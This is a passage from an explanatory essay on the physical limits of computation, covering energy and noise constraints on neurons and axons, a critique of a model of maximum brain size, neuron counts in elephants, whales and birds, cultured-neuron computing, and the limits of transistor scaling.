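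The information rates depend on the stimulus used in the test. For a blowfly photoreceptor, a flicker tailored to the cell would roughly double the rate, and natural scenes would lower it by 10 to 20%. Both changes are small compared with the 25-fold difference in energy.

Spiking neurons show a similar trade-off. Laughlin cites recordings from the guinea pig's retina in which "sluggish" cells send 20 bits a second at 3 bits per spike, while "brisk" cells send 40 bits a second at 1 bit per spike. The brisk cells thus send twice the information but use about six times the spikes. The sluggish cells carry 64% of the information sent down the optic nerve. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* compares a motion-sensitive neuron in two families of fly and reports that the blowfly's neuron conveys 20% more information than the flesh fly's but fires about 45% more spikes.

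A brain can therefore save energy by dividing a message among many slow, imprecise cells. The saving is limited because every extra cell uses a fixed amount of energy. Laughlin (2004), in *Relationships Between Energy Consumption and Information Capacity Illustrated by Fly Photoreceptors*, notes that dividing the message saves energy only because cells that signal less also take less energy to maintain.

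### Why synapses can afford to fail

Attwell and Laughlin assumed that three out of four spikes reaching a cortical synapse release no transmitter. A simple model shows why this can be energy-efficient, even though each spike has already used energy to get there.

If a synapse has one packet of transmitter ready, with a 25% chance of release when a spike arrives, 75% of spikes release nothing. With ten such packets, only 6% of spikes release nothing, but the average spike releases 2.5 packets when one would be enough to signal its arrival. The table assumes that a spike arrives in one time slot out of every 20 and that the synapse never releases a packet without a spike. The last column adds a fixed amount of energy to every spike, equal to a fifth of the energy of one packet. That is roughly a synapse's share of the energy used to carry the spike and maintain the resting potential, according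 to the corrected energy budget for a rodent neuron.

| Packets ready | Spikes that release at least one | Bits passed on per spike | Bits per packet released | Bits per packet's worth of energy, with fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 58% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 94% | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The synapse with ten packets passes on 4.6 times as much information as the synapse with one, but it uses ten times as much transmitter. If only the transmitter required energy, the least reliable synapse would be the most efficient. But the spike also uses energy, which is wasted when the synapse fails to pass it on. When both are counted, the most efficient of the three designs still misses 42% of spikes. Schreiber and colleagues studied the general case of signals made up of random events, such as channel openings or packet releases. They found that energy efficiency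 peaks at a number of events that depends on the fixed energy use and the noise already in the incoming signal.

Failures matter even less when a neuron adds up input from many synapses. If about 2,500 releases make it fire, that number varies randomly by about 50, or 2%, so making each synapse reliable would improve the sum very little. A neuron that depends on a few particular synapses can't average out failures, so a reliable connection may be worth the extra resources it uses.

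### How one channel can start a false spike

A photoreceptor with too few channels sends a noisier signal. The effect can be worse in an axon because spikes are all or nothing, so random channel openings can trigger a complete spike when the neuron has not sent one.

A higher voltage makes a sodium channel more likely to open, but thermal motion sometimes opens one even in a resting membrane. Sodium then flows in and raises the voltage nearby. In a thick axon, the charge quickly spreads along the wide core, and the rise is tiny. A thin axon's narrow core resists this flow, and its small membrane area lets little charge leak out, so the same current raises the voltage much more. If the voltage reaches the threshold, it triggers a full spike.

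One can estimate the size of the effect by treating the channel and the axon as two resistors in series, with 0.11 V driving sodium inwards. A typical channel has a conductance of 20 picosiemens, which is a resistance of 5 × 10^10 ohms. The resistance of a long axon, measured from a point inside it, is

R = √(R_m R_i)/(π d^(3/2)),

where d is the diameter, R_m the resistance of a unit area of membrane and R_i that of the fluid in the core. For one of their models, Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, use 20,000 Ω cm² for R_m and 70 Ω cm for R_i. With these values, a single open channel can raise the voltage by at most the following amounts.

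| Axon diameter | Resistance of the axon (10^9 ohms) | Largest rise from one open channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 µm | 0.4 | 0.8 mV |
| 0.5 µm | 1.1 | 2.3 mV |
| 0.3 µm | 2.3 | 4.8 mV |
| 0.2 µm | 4.2 | 8.5 mV |
| 0.1 µm | 11.9 | 21 mV |

A rise of roughly 15 millivolts is enough to start a spike. In an axon 0.1 micrometres across, one channel can produce that rise if it stays open long enough to charge the membrane, whereas at 0.2 micrometres two or more would have to open together.

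How often this happens depends on timing, which the estimate leaves out. Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, therefore built a simulator in which every channel opens and closes at random, with probabilities that depend on the local voltage. They ran it on axons 1 millimetre long and 0.025 to 3 micrometres in diameter, and counted the spontaneous spikes. Below 0.1 micrometres, single channels set off more than five spikes a second. Doubling or halving the channel density made little difference.

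Faisal, John White and Laughlin extended the work in 2005 with models of a squid axon and of an axon from a mammal's cortex. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* lists critical diameters of 0.15 micrometres for the cortical axon and 0.2 micrometres for the squid axon. Below these diameters, the rate of false spikes rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner, and at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres false spikes make the axon useless for communication.

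Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a neuron in a rat's cortex fires only four real spikes a second, fewer than the five false ones that arise each second in a single millimetre of axon. If all 40 millimetres of a rodent neuron's axon misfired at that rate, the neuron would send about 200 false spikes a second, and each would use energy and release transmitter like a real one.

The thinnest axons that anatomists had measured were about as thin as the model allows. Faisal and Laughlin list the fibres that carry pain signals, at 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres, the parallel fibres of the cerebellum, which average 0.2, and the local branches of cortical neurons, which average 0.3. Thin axons save space and energy, so natural selection should favour them, and noise would explain why they are no thinner. The match doesn't prove this, because something else could impose a similar minimum. *The effect of cell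 size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* suggests one possibility. In its simulations, neuronal compartments less than 5 micrometres across fire more than ten false spikes a second whatever their channel density, but they also seem to lack room for the mitochondria that would have to supply their ATP.

### Noise in axons above the limit

Axons somewhat thicker than the minimum transmit spikes, but with some errors. Faisal and Laughlin (2007) sent the same pattern of spikes 60 times down a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres wide. About one false spike appeared per second. Fewer than 1% of spikes failed to arrive, even in thinner axons, because a spike opens so many channels that it continues even if a few fail to open.

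Noise mainly disrupted the timing of spikes. The front of a spike depends on the few sodium channels that open first, and their number varies, so the spike speeds up and slows down as it travels. Occasionally it jumps several hundred micrometres ahead to a spot where a few channels are already open by chance. Over 2 millimetres, the spread in arrival times grew from 0.38 to 0.6 milliseconds, and the information per spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6, so a synapse at the far end receives about a quarter less information for the same energy. These effects are negligible in axons wider than 0.5 micrometres.

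### Whether the limit can move

Faisal and Laughlin varied the density and conductance of the channels, the resistance of the membrane and core, and the temperature, each by up to 50%. In every case the noise effects persisted, the axon became too noisy to use, or it could not fire. The resistor estimate suggests why the minimum diameter changes so little. For the same rise in voltage, the diameter varies as the conductance of one channel to the power of two thirds, and as the membrane resistance to the power of one third. Halving the channel's conductance to 10 picosiemens, the lowest value among known channels of this kind, would reduce the minimum only from 0.1 micrometres to about 0.063. The axon would also need more of these weaker channels to carry its spikes. The minimum is an engineering limit that depends on the proteins neurons use, but ordinary variation in those proteins shifts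 it only modestly.

Warmth makes thin axons more reliable, although it increases thermal noise. Between 6 and 37 °C, the thermal energy k_B T rises by only 11%, while channels open and close several times faster. A channel that opens by chance therefore closes before letting in much charge. Laughlin concludes that a high body temperature eases the limit on how thin axons can be.

Coding signals differently could avoid part of the problem. A graded signal like the photoreceptor's has no threshold and cannot produce a false spike, but it fades with distance, so it suits only short connections. A neuron that fires only when several axons deliver spikes together does not respond to isolated false spikes, but this requires more axons. Faisal and Laughlin also suggest that neurons could use patterns that axons transmit reliably, such as bursts, in which the first spike leaves the channels in a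 more uniform state for the next.

Direct tests are difficult because the axons are so thin. Experimenters usually record from pairs of neurons less than 500 micrometres apart, and over that distance the predicted jitter is only about 0.1 milliseconds. Faisal and Laughlin proposed growing single neurons over arrays of electrodes and then cooling them or blocking some of their sodium channels, which should increase the jitter. Spikes sometimes fail to arrive in intact brain tissue, but failures are so rare in the simulations that channel noise is unlikely to be the cause. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* argues that random channel openings also change a spike's shape as it travels, which alters the strength of the signal at the synapse.

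The most serious challenge to the supposed minimum axon width comes from anatomy. *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function* reports that unmyelinated axons in the mouse brain have swellings about 200 nanometres across, joined by a cable only about 60 nanometres wide, well below that minimum. By the resistor estimate, one open channel in a uniform axon that thin would raise the voltage by 37 millivolts, more than enough to trigger a false spike.

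Real axons of this shape might escape the problem, because the swellings add membrane that absorbs charge and the thin stretches may contain few sodium channels. The swellings could also make room for mitochondria. *Morphological specializations of mosquito CO2-sensing olfactory receptor neurons* describes an axon with pronounced swellings full of mitochondria, next to axons of two other types that are not beaded. Faisal and Laughlin simulated axons of even diameter, so a limit of 0.1 micrometres may apply to cylinders but not to the narrowest part of a beaded axon. A simulation that includes the beads and the real positions of the channels could show whether the thin stretches break the limit or whether the limit just has to be measured differently for beaded axons.

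## Could a brain be larger, faster or denser?

Random channel openings prevent axons from being much thinner, so to do more, a brain must grow, carry signals faster or pack its cells more closely. In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995), Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick examined these options and concluded that the human brain is within 10 to 20% of its absolute maximum. Several of their calculations are wrong, and their idea of what a brain does is questionable, but their model is still useful because it shows how size, speed and wiring trade off.

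They measured intelligence by how many stored memories a brain can compare with its present situation in a given time. Each synapse counts as one memory, and an incoming signal must be able to reach all of them. The response time is the time a signal needs to cross the brain plus the time it spends at synapses on the way.

### Blood supply and cooling

A larger brain produces more heat, which the blood has to carry away through vessels that take up room. To estimate how much room, Cochrane and colleagues imagined joining eight equal brains into one with twice the radius. Each keeps its own vessels, but the combined brain also needs an artery to bring blood to its centre and a vein to take it out. Each time the radius doubles, the main artery has to carry eight times as much blood. If the blood flows at the same speed, the artery needs eight times the cross-section, and it is also twice as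 long, so its volume grows sixteenfold while the brain's grows eightfold. After a few doublings, the vessels' share of the brain's volume doubles each time.

By their figures, blood fills about a fourteenth of the human brain. Three doublings of the brain's radius would raise that share to 14%, 29% and then 57%, which supports their conclusion that the radius could double about three times before vessels took up half the space. Such a brain would hold well over 200 times as much nervous tissue as ours. Blood pressure would not prevent this growth either. The drag in each new level of vessels is only 63% of that in the level below, so the total never exceeds 7.2 kilopascals, and the heart supplies about 13 kilopascals.

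These estimates are, if anything, too strict. Blood flows faster in wide vessels than in narrow ones, so the main arteries could be thinner than the model assumes. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) also puts the vessels' share of the brain at about 4%, and from there the brain's radius could grow more than twelvefold before vessels filled half of it. Heat is a mild problem at our size. About three quarters of a litre of blood passes through the human brain each minute, and it can remove 20 watts of heat while warming by 0.4 °C.

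Cochrane and colleagues later misapply their own rule by doubling the vessels' share with each doubling of the brain's volume instead of its radius. They conclude that a brain eight times as large would have so many vessels that its performance would fall. But that brain would have only twice the radius, so by their original rule vessels would take up 14% of it, and it would hold 7.4 times as much tissue as ours.

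### What thicker axons buy

A spike moves forward because current spreads along the core of the axon and raises the voltage of the membrane ahead. The distance over which this works is

λ = √(r_m/r_i),

where r_m is the resistance of the membrane around a unit length of axon and r_i is that of the core inside it. In a bare axon of diameter d, r_m falls in proportion to 1/d and r_i in proportion to 1/d², so λ grows as √d. The time the membrane takes to charge does not depend on d, so speed also grows as √d. To double the speed, the axon must be four times as thick, which gives it sixteen times the volume.

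Cochrane and colleagues state the square-root law correctly but then allow only four times the volume for twice the speed. A brain made of such axons would be wider by the cube root of four, or 1.59. Signals moving twice as fast would then cross it in 79% of the time, a gain of about 25%. With the correct factor of sixteen, the brain would be 2.52 times as wide and signals would take 26% longer to cross it, so thickening every bare axon would make a brain slower.

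The 25% figure is right for axons with myelin. If the myelin thickens in proportion to the fibre, its resistance per unit length stays the same while the core's still falls as 1/d². Both λ and the speed then grow in proportion to d, and a common rule of thumb for mammals is 6 metres a second for each micrometre of outer diameter. Doubling the speed therefore takes twice the diameter and four times the volume, as the paper assumes. However, the paper applies the square-root law to these axons too, and gets the right figure only because two mistakes cancel.

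The gain is larger if axons fill less of the brain. Cochrane and colleagues assign myelinated fibres 90% of the space, but Hofman puts white matter at about 35% of the human brain. If a third of the brain consists of myelinated axons and all of them double in diameter, the brain's volume doubles and signals cross it 59% faster. But the brain would have to grow to 2,800 cubic centimetres to save less than 4 milliseconds on a crossing that now takes about 10.

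Evolution has thickened only a few axons, which takes fewer resources than thickening them all. Hofman reports that Wang and colleagues found more wide, myelinated fibres and fewer thin, unmyelinated ones in the white matter of larger brains. Signals in the fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds whatever the species. Less urgent signals travel in thinner fibres.

### How many connections are best

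If every element of a brain connected directly to every other, a signal would need only one step to reach any memory, but the wiring would be enormous. With fewer connections the brain can be smaller, but each signal has to pass through more synapses. For M elements with I connections each, Cochrane and colleagues take the number of steps as

P = log M / log I,

and the number of connecting paths as I × M/2. They assume 2 milliseconds per synapse, a speed of 10 metres a second, 10^15 synapses and a brain whose volume grows in proportion to the number of paths. Its diameter then grows as the cube root of I. The table applies these rules, starting from their normal brain, which has 10,000 connections per element and a diameter of 10 centimetres. The row for 1,000 connections is an addition to their three cases.

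| Connections per element | Steps | Time at synapses | Diameter as printed | Diameter by the cube-root rule | Time to cross | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 0.6 cm | 0.6 ms | 101 ms |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 ms | – | 4.6 cm | 4.6 ms | 15 ms |
| 10,000 | 4 | 8 ms | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 ms | 18 ms |
| 10^15 | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 460 m | 46 s | 46 s |

The printed diameters for the two extreme brains do not follow from the rule, and the paper gives 10 milliseconds instead of 8 for four synapses. These errors do not matter much, since both extremes remain far worse than the middle. A more serious problem is that 10,000 connections are not the best choice, because the total time is shortest at about 900. Cochrane and colleagues assumed that a design is best when the time at synapses equals the time spent crossing, but the sum of two quantities is not generally smallest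 where they are equal.

Their conclusion partly holds under a more realistic assumption about volume. Under the cube-root rule, the brain with two connections per element would need to fit 10^15 synapses into a tenth of a cubic centimetre, about 15,000 times more densely than in real human cortex. But synapses and cell bodies take up space however few long connections there are. If only a third of the volume varies with the number of paths, the best number of connections rises to about 7,000, or about 4,000 with Merkle's figure of one millisecond per synapse. That is reasonably close to the roughly 8,000 synapses on a typical neuron. However, the total time barely changes between 1,000 and 10,000 connections, so the model cannot explain why the brain has the number it does. This supports Cochrane and colleagues' own advice not to treat the brain's connectivity as a requirement for intelligence.

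Hofman gets a different number by counting clusters of neurons instead of synapses. He estimates that each cluster in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, which puts any two clusters about two steps apart.

### What remains of the 10 to 20%

Even the paper's own graph does not support the headline figure. It places the human brain 20 to 30% below the best possible performance, and the best-performing brain at about twice the volume of ours. The paper also claims that the crossing time of 10 to 20 milliseconds matches the duration of a spike, which it treats as the brain's clock cycle. But a spike lasts only a millisecond or two, and neurons have no common clock.

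More seriously, the paper defines intelligence as memory reached per unit of time but then compares brains mostly by time. Doubling the brain's volume while keeping the axons the same doubles the number of synapses but raises response time only from 18 to about 21 milliseconds, so the brain reaches about 75% more memory per millisecond. By that definition, a larger brain is more intelligent until blood vessels leave too little room for other tissue, which happens only at hundreds of times the present volume.

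A brain also probably does not compare each input with everything it remembers. On Lennie's energy budget, only about one cortical neuron in 300 can be strongly active at any moment, so the brain would not have enough energy to run the search that Cochrane and colleagues wanted to speed up. Their account of diminishing returns still holds. Thicker axons bring modest gains in speed for large increases in volume, and a wide range of designs perform about equally well. A brain close to the model's optimum could still be improved in ways the model leaves out, such as smaller cells.

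### Elephants, whales and the limits of size

Hofman bases his own limit on space. Across monkeys, apes and humans, the volume of grey matter grows almost in proportion to brain volume, but white matter grows as brain volume to the power of 1.24. White matter makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of ours, and by Hofman's estimate it would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. The space left for the cerebellum, brainstem and other parts would peak at 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of about 3,500, then shrink to nothing at about 8,750 as the cortex and its wiring filled the brain.

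Hofman puts the peak of processing power at 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of our own brain. An earlier model by Prothero and Sundsten, which he cites, puts a similar turning point at 2,800 cubic centimetres, because deeper folds would make the opening too narrow for fibres to leave the cortex. Both figures come from extending trends well beyond the largest existing primate brain. Hofman's curve also measures the room left for other structures, so treating it as a measure of processing power is an assumption.

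Larger brains exist in animals with other proportions. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) describes an African elephant's brain that weighed 4.6 kilograms. Its parts outside the cortex weighed over 1.7 kilograms, more than four times Hofman's maximum for primates. Hofman's limit assumes a primate design, so the elephant does not refute it, but it shows that neither space nor blood supply stops a brain from growing to more than three times the size of ours. Sperm whales have brains of almost 8 kilograms.

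These brains have surprisingly few neurons in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted them using the isotropic fractionator method. They ground the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained intact, stirred the mixture until it was uniform, and counted the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. They then used an antibody that binds to the nuclei of neurons to find what fraction of the cells were neurons. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues applied the same method to half of a whale's brain, cutting its cortex into 148 blocks, and doubled the count to estimate the total for the whole brain (*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, 2025).

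| | Human | Minke whale | African elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1,350 g | 2,684 g | 4,619 g |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 57 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | about 69 billion | 54 billion | 251 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 3.2 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Neurons per milligram of cortical grey matter | 21,450 | 2,367 | 3,661 |

The elephant's cortex has more than twice the mass of the human cortex but a third of the neurons. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the cortex grows, so the number of neurons increases much more slowly than the cortex's volume. This happens much less in primates. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that humans are cleverer than elephants because they have more cortical neurons. The counts fit this explanation, but only a handful of species have been compared, too few to rule out other differences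 between the animals.

The whale numbers are in dispute. Earlier researchers used stereology, which means counting cells in sampled slices of tissue and scaling up, and estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the new figure. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used the same method and reported over 37 billion neocortical neurons in the long-finned pilot whale, more than in humans. Researchers who use the fractionator had expected about 3 billion, extrapolating from related hoofed animals, and they suspect that the stereologists sampled too few places.

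The new count covered the whole hemisphere and fits the pattern for related land animals, but it comes from a single whale and from a team that includes the method's co-inventor. The team kept the other half of the brain for microscopy, so the two methods could now be compared on the same brain, one on each half. Until that is done, the lower figure seems more likely but not certain. If the higher figures were right, whales would have both a large brain and many cortical neurons, and enlarging a brain would be a more efficient way to gain neurons than the elephant suggests.

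### What birds show about density and energy

Birds pack neurons most densely. Crows and parrots rival chimpanzees in many intelligence tests, though their brains weigh 10 to 20 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs 400 grams, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022). In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) counted neurons in the brains of 28 bird species using the isotropic fractionator. At equal brain mass, parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates and two to four times as many as rodents.

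Birds also have a larger share of these neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to our cortex. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the same data to compare the pallium with the cerebellum. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, whereas mammals have 0.26.

A brain can be dense and still have long connections if only a few of its cells have them. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a co-author of the bird study, explains in Neuroscience News' *Study Gives New Meaning to the Term 'Bird Brain'* that most bird neurons are small and locally connected, and only a small fraction grow large enough to reach distant areas. Cochrane and colleagues gave every element the same number of connections, which rules out this arrangement.

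A pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron, which limits the energy needed to run a brain with so many neurons. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) measured this in ten pigeons for *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*. They injected a radioactive form of glucose, followed its uptake in the brain with a PET scanner, and took blood samples to show how much was in circulation. In awake birds, brain tissue used 27.3 micromoles of glucose a minute per 100 grams. Dividing by the neuron density from the 2016 study gave 1.86 × 10^-9 micromoles a minute for each neuron.

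A pigeon's neuron uses about 0.09 nanowatts, including its share of the supporting cells, given that a mole of glucose yields about 2.8 million joules when fully oxidised. A human neuron uses about 0.23 nanowatts, which is the brain's 20 watts divided by its 86 billion neurons. But a gram of pigeon brain uses 13 milliwatts, nearly as much as the 15 used by a gram of human brain. A pigeon uses less energy per neuron mainly because its brain has about 2.3 times as many neurons per gram.

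Von Eugen and colleagues think the difference is too large for cell size alone to explain, and suggest that a bird's higher body temperature or the layout of its brain may contribute. In Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals*, Herculano-Houzel replies that the result is "exactly the math you'd expect" from the difference in density. The arithmetic supports her, but it doesn't explain why mammals with denser brains don't make the same saving. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* compares six mammals and finds that glucose use per gram rises in step with neuron density, so a neuron in a dense brain uses about as much energy as one in a sparse brain. By that rule, a gram of pigeon brain should use more than twice as much energy as a gram of ours. It doesn't, and nobody has identified why.

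If a brain of human mass had a pigeon brain's neuron density and energy use per neuron, it would hold about 200 billion neurons and run on 17 watts. A real one would probably hold fewer, because signals would have farther to go and more neurons would need long, thick axons. Each neuron might also do less work. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* notes that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the large cells that send long fibres across the mammalian cortex, and may therefore need more neurons for the same computation. Still, birds are strong evidence against the claim that living cells are already close to their limit, because bird brains use space better than mammal brains do, with the same kinds of channels, membranes and synapses.

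Energy use can also be compared per synapse. According to *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, a synapse in human or rhesus monkey cortex uses perhaps a fifth or a sixth as much glucose as one in a rat or a cat. Large primate brains may therefore save energy in a way that energy use per neuron does not show.

### What an engineered brain would have to change

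Cochrane and colleagues argue that a tenfold improvement would require faster transmission, faster synapses, shorter spikes and better heat removal simultaneously. In their normal brain, signals spend 10 milliseconds crossing the brain and 8 at synapses, for a response time of 18 milliseconds. Making only the axons instantaneous would cut this to 8 milliseconds, a factor of 2.25, and making only the synapses instantaneous would cut it to 10. A tenfold reduction therefore requires large improvements in both.

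Better insulation would let spikes travel faster in fibres of the same width. Widening the fibres is impractical because ten times the speed would require ten times the diameter and a hundred times the cross-section. Cochrane and colleagues suggest using a better insulator or replacing the axon's salty fluid with a conducting polymer. A signal in a metal wire or an optical fibre can cross 10 centimetres in about a nanosecond, but no cell is known to build such a line.

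Synaptic delay is much shorter at electrical synapses, which some neurons already have. In these, channels join two cells directly and pass current in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Chemical synapses are slower, but learning depends largely on changes in their strength, so a faster replacement would also have to be able to change strength. Charging the receiving cell's membrane takes time too, and doing it faster takes more energy, as in the blowfly's photoreceptors.

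A neuron cannot begin a new spike until the last one has ended, so spikes of one or two milliseconds limit it to several hundred a second. Cortical neurons fire far below that limit on average because they lack the energy to fire faster. Shorter spikes would therefore make the timing of signals more precise more than they would increase their number, unless each spike also used less energy. They would also require faster ion channels that did not upset the cell's resting voltage.

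A brain that did everything ten times as often, at the same energy per event, would need up to 200 watts. At the present blood flow, that would warm the blood passing through it by about 4 °C. Oxygen would limit the brain before heat did, because it already takes roughly 40% of the oxygen in its blood and could burn only two and a half times as much fuel without more flow. Ten times the flow would be 7.5 litres a minute, more than a resting adult's heart pumps to the whole body.

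Cochrane and colleagues conclude that genetic engineering could not deliver a tenfold gain. That seems right for speed, because each change would require others. Their argument is weaker for the number of neurons, since birds show that a twofold gain is possible without any new material.

### Neurons grown outside a body

Neurons in a dish don't have to fit inside a skull, pass through a birth canal or rely on a heart for blood, and some researchers now use them as computing hardware. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip had learned to play a simple version of the video game *Pong*. Electrodes stimulated the cells to signal where the ball was, and the cells' activity in other areas moved the paddle. The cells received regular stimulation after a hit and irregular stimulation after a miss. Rallies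 grew longer within five minutes of play, but not in cultures that received no such feedback. The improvement was small, and other neuroscientists objected to the team's description of the cells as sentient.

Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues reported in 2023 using an organoid, a small ball of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, to identify which of eight people was speaking a vowel. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training. The organoid did only part of the computation, because an ordinary computer program interpreted its activity. Cortical Labs launched a commercial machine with living neurons in 2025.

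These experiments show that cultured neurons can adapt to a task, but not that they can do it faster or with less energy than a chip. Their spikes and synapses work like those in a brain, and no faster. At the human brain's average power per neuron, 800,000 neurons need only about 0.2 milliwatts, but the equipment that warms, feeds, stimulates and records them needs far more. Size is also limited, because a culture without blood vessels gets its oxygen by diffusion from the surface, and cells more than a few hundred micrometres deep tend to die. Organoids therefore seldom grow beyond a few millimetres, and larger ones need a supply of blood vessels.

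## Silicon circuits at their smallest useful size

An axon cannot be much thinner than 0.1 micrometres, because single ion channels would then start false spikes. Transistors are already far smaller, but they too become unreliable below a certain size. For about sixty years, manufacturers made chips cheaper, faster and more efficient mainly by shrinking the transistor's gate. *The future transistors* (Cao, Bu and colleagues, 2023) cites an industry roadmap's forecast that gate lengths will stop shrinking at 14 nanometres in low-power chips and at 12 nanometres, or 22 cells of the silicon crystal, in fast ones.

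### Electrons that leak through the barrier

To switch a transistor off, the gate raises an energy barrier in the channel. Heat still carries a few electrons over it, with the same chance of about exp(−E/k_B T) per attempt as for a stored bit. Others tunnel, which means that they pass through the barrier without having the energy to climb it. Quantum mechanics gives the chance of tunnelling through a barrier of height E and width a as roughly

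exp(−2a√(2mE)/ħ),

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and m is the electron's effective mass, which depends on the material.

In silicon, an electron moving along the channel can behave as if it had 0.19 times its normal mass, which makes tunnelling easier. At 300 K, the chance of an electron going over a 0.5 eV barrier is 4 × 10^-9. The chance of it tunnelling through is 2 × 10^-14 if the barrier is 10 nanometres wide, 6 × 10^-9 at 6 nanometres and 8 × 10^-5 at 3 nanometres. Most of the leakage therefore comes from tunnelling when the barrier is narrower than about 6 nanometres.

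This rough figure agrees with what the industry long believed. Berkeley Lab (2016) quotes the researcher Sujay Desai as saying that manufacturers did not consider gates shorter than 5 nanometres. His team made a 1-nanometre gate work by replacing silicon with molybdenum disulphide, so the limit depends on the channel material.

Electrons also tunnel from the gate into the channel through the thin insulator between them. Manufacturers used to thin this layer with each generation to strengthen the gate's control, until too much current leaked through. They then changed to insulators with a higher dielectric constant, which give the same capacitance in a thicker layer. In a short channel, the electric fields of the terminals at the two ends also reach into the channel and weaken the gate's control. Since 2011 manufacturers have countered this by making the channel an upright fin with the gate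 around three sides.

### Why the supply voltage has stopped falling

These changes of shape and material do not alter the thermal leakage over the barrier. To cut this leakage tenfold, the gate must raise the barrier by k_B T ln 10, which is 0.06 eV at 300 K. The gate voltage must therefore change by at least 60 millivolts for each factor of ten, and by more if the other terminals also affect the barrier. Shrinking the transistor does not lower this minimum, which depends only on temperature.

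A swing of 0.2 volts can reduce the current by a factor of about 2,000 at most. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that a practical chip needs 0.2 volts to limit leakage and another 0.3 volts to drive enough current when the transistor is on. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts.

Much lower voltages are possible in principle. Swanson and Meindl calculated that a logic gate can still work at 36 millivolts, which is 2k_B T ln 2 divided by the charge of an electron. (Ho and colleagues give the right value but omit the logarithm from the formula, which would make it 103 millivolts.) At 36 millivolts, a transistor that is on carries only four times the current of one that is off. Zhai and colleagues found that in real circuits, lowering the voltage stops reducing the energy per operation at about 0.2 volts. Below that, a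 circuit becomes so slow that the extra energy leaked during each operation exceeds the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

The voltage matters because it enters the power squared. Muralidhar, Borovica-Gajic and Buyya (2022), in *Energy Efficient Computing Systems*, give the power that a chip uses for switching as

P = ACV²f,

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and A the fraction of the circuit that switches in each cycle. Suppose that engineers halve every dimension and also the voltage. Each transistor then has half the capacitance and can switch twice as fast, and four times as many fit on the chip. The heat per unit area changes by 4 × ½ × ¼ × 2 = 1, so it stays the same. Robert Dennard of IBM described this rule in 1974, and chipmakers followed it for about thirty years. If the voltage cannot fall, the factor of ¼ disappears and the heat per unit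 area quadruples. Manufacturers responded by holding clock frequencies roughly level and putting several processors on each chip.

### Differences between transistors

Small transistors also differ more from one another. Manufacturers add foreign atoms, called dopants, to control how silicon conducts. The number of dopants in a region varies between transistors by about 10% if the average is 100, but by 50% if the average is four. Cao and colleagues list similar variation in the thickness of the channel and insulator, the length of the channel and the grain of the metal gate. All these variations shift the voltage at which a transistor turns on.

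Ion channels follow the same square-root rule, but their noise changes from moment to moment, so a neuron can average it over time. A transistor with too few dopants, however, has a permanent fault. In a chip with 80 billion transistors, a deviation that affects one in a billion will occur about 80 times. Designers therefore have to set the supply voltage high enough for the worst transistors, even though most would work with less.

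### Heat per square centimetre

NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) introduced in 2022 and widely used by AI companies, gives off up to 700 watts of heat from a chip of 814 square millimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, put the practical limit for cooling a flat chip at several hundred watts per square centimetre. In one experiment, pumping water through fine channels in silicon removed 790 watts per square centimetre, and the estimated maximum for this method is about 1,000.

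Refrigerating a chip cannot reduce the total energy below the Landauer bound at room temperature. An ideal refrigerator that takes heat Q from a chip at temperature T and releases it into a room at 300 K brings the total energy to Q × 300/T. The bound on Q is proportional to T, so T cancels out. Zhirnov and colleagues add that tunnelling does not decrease with temperature, so a very small switch would need more energy in total when cold.

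Cooling could still save energy in a chip that works far above the bound. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the limit of 60 millivolts per decade falls to 15. If the supply voltage fell in proportion, the switching energy would drop fifteenfold, and running an ideal refrigerator would bring the total to only 3.9 times that reduced energy. Real refrigerators are much less efficient, and variation between transistors would keep the voltage from falling so far.

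### What a "2 nm" process measures

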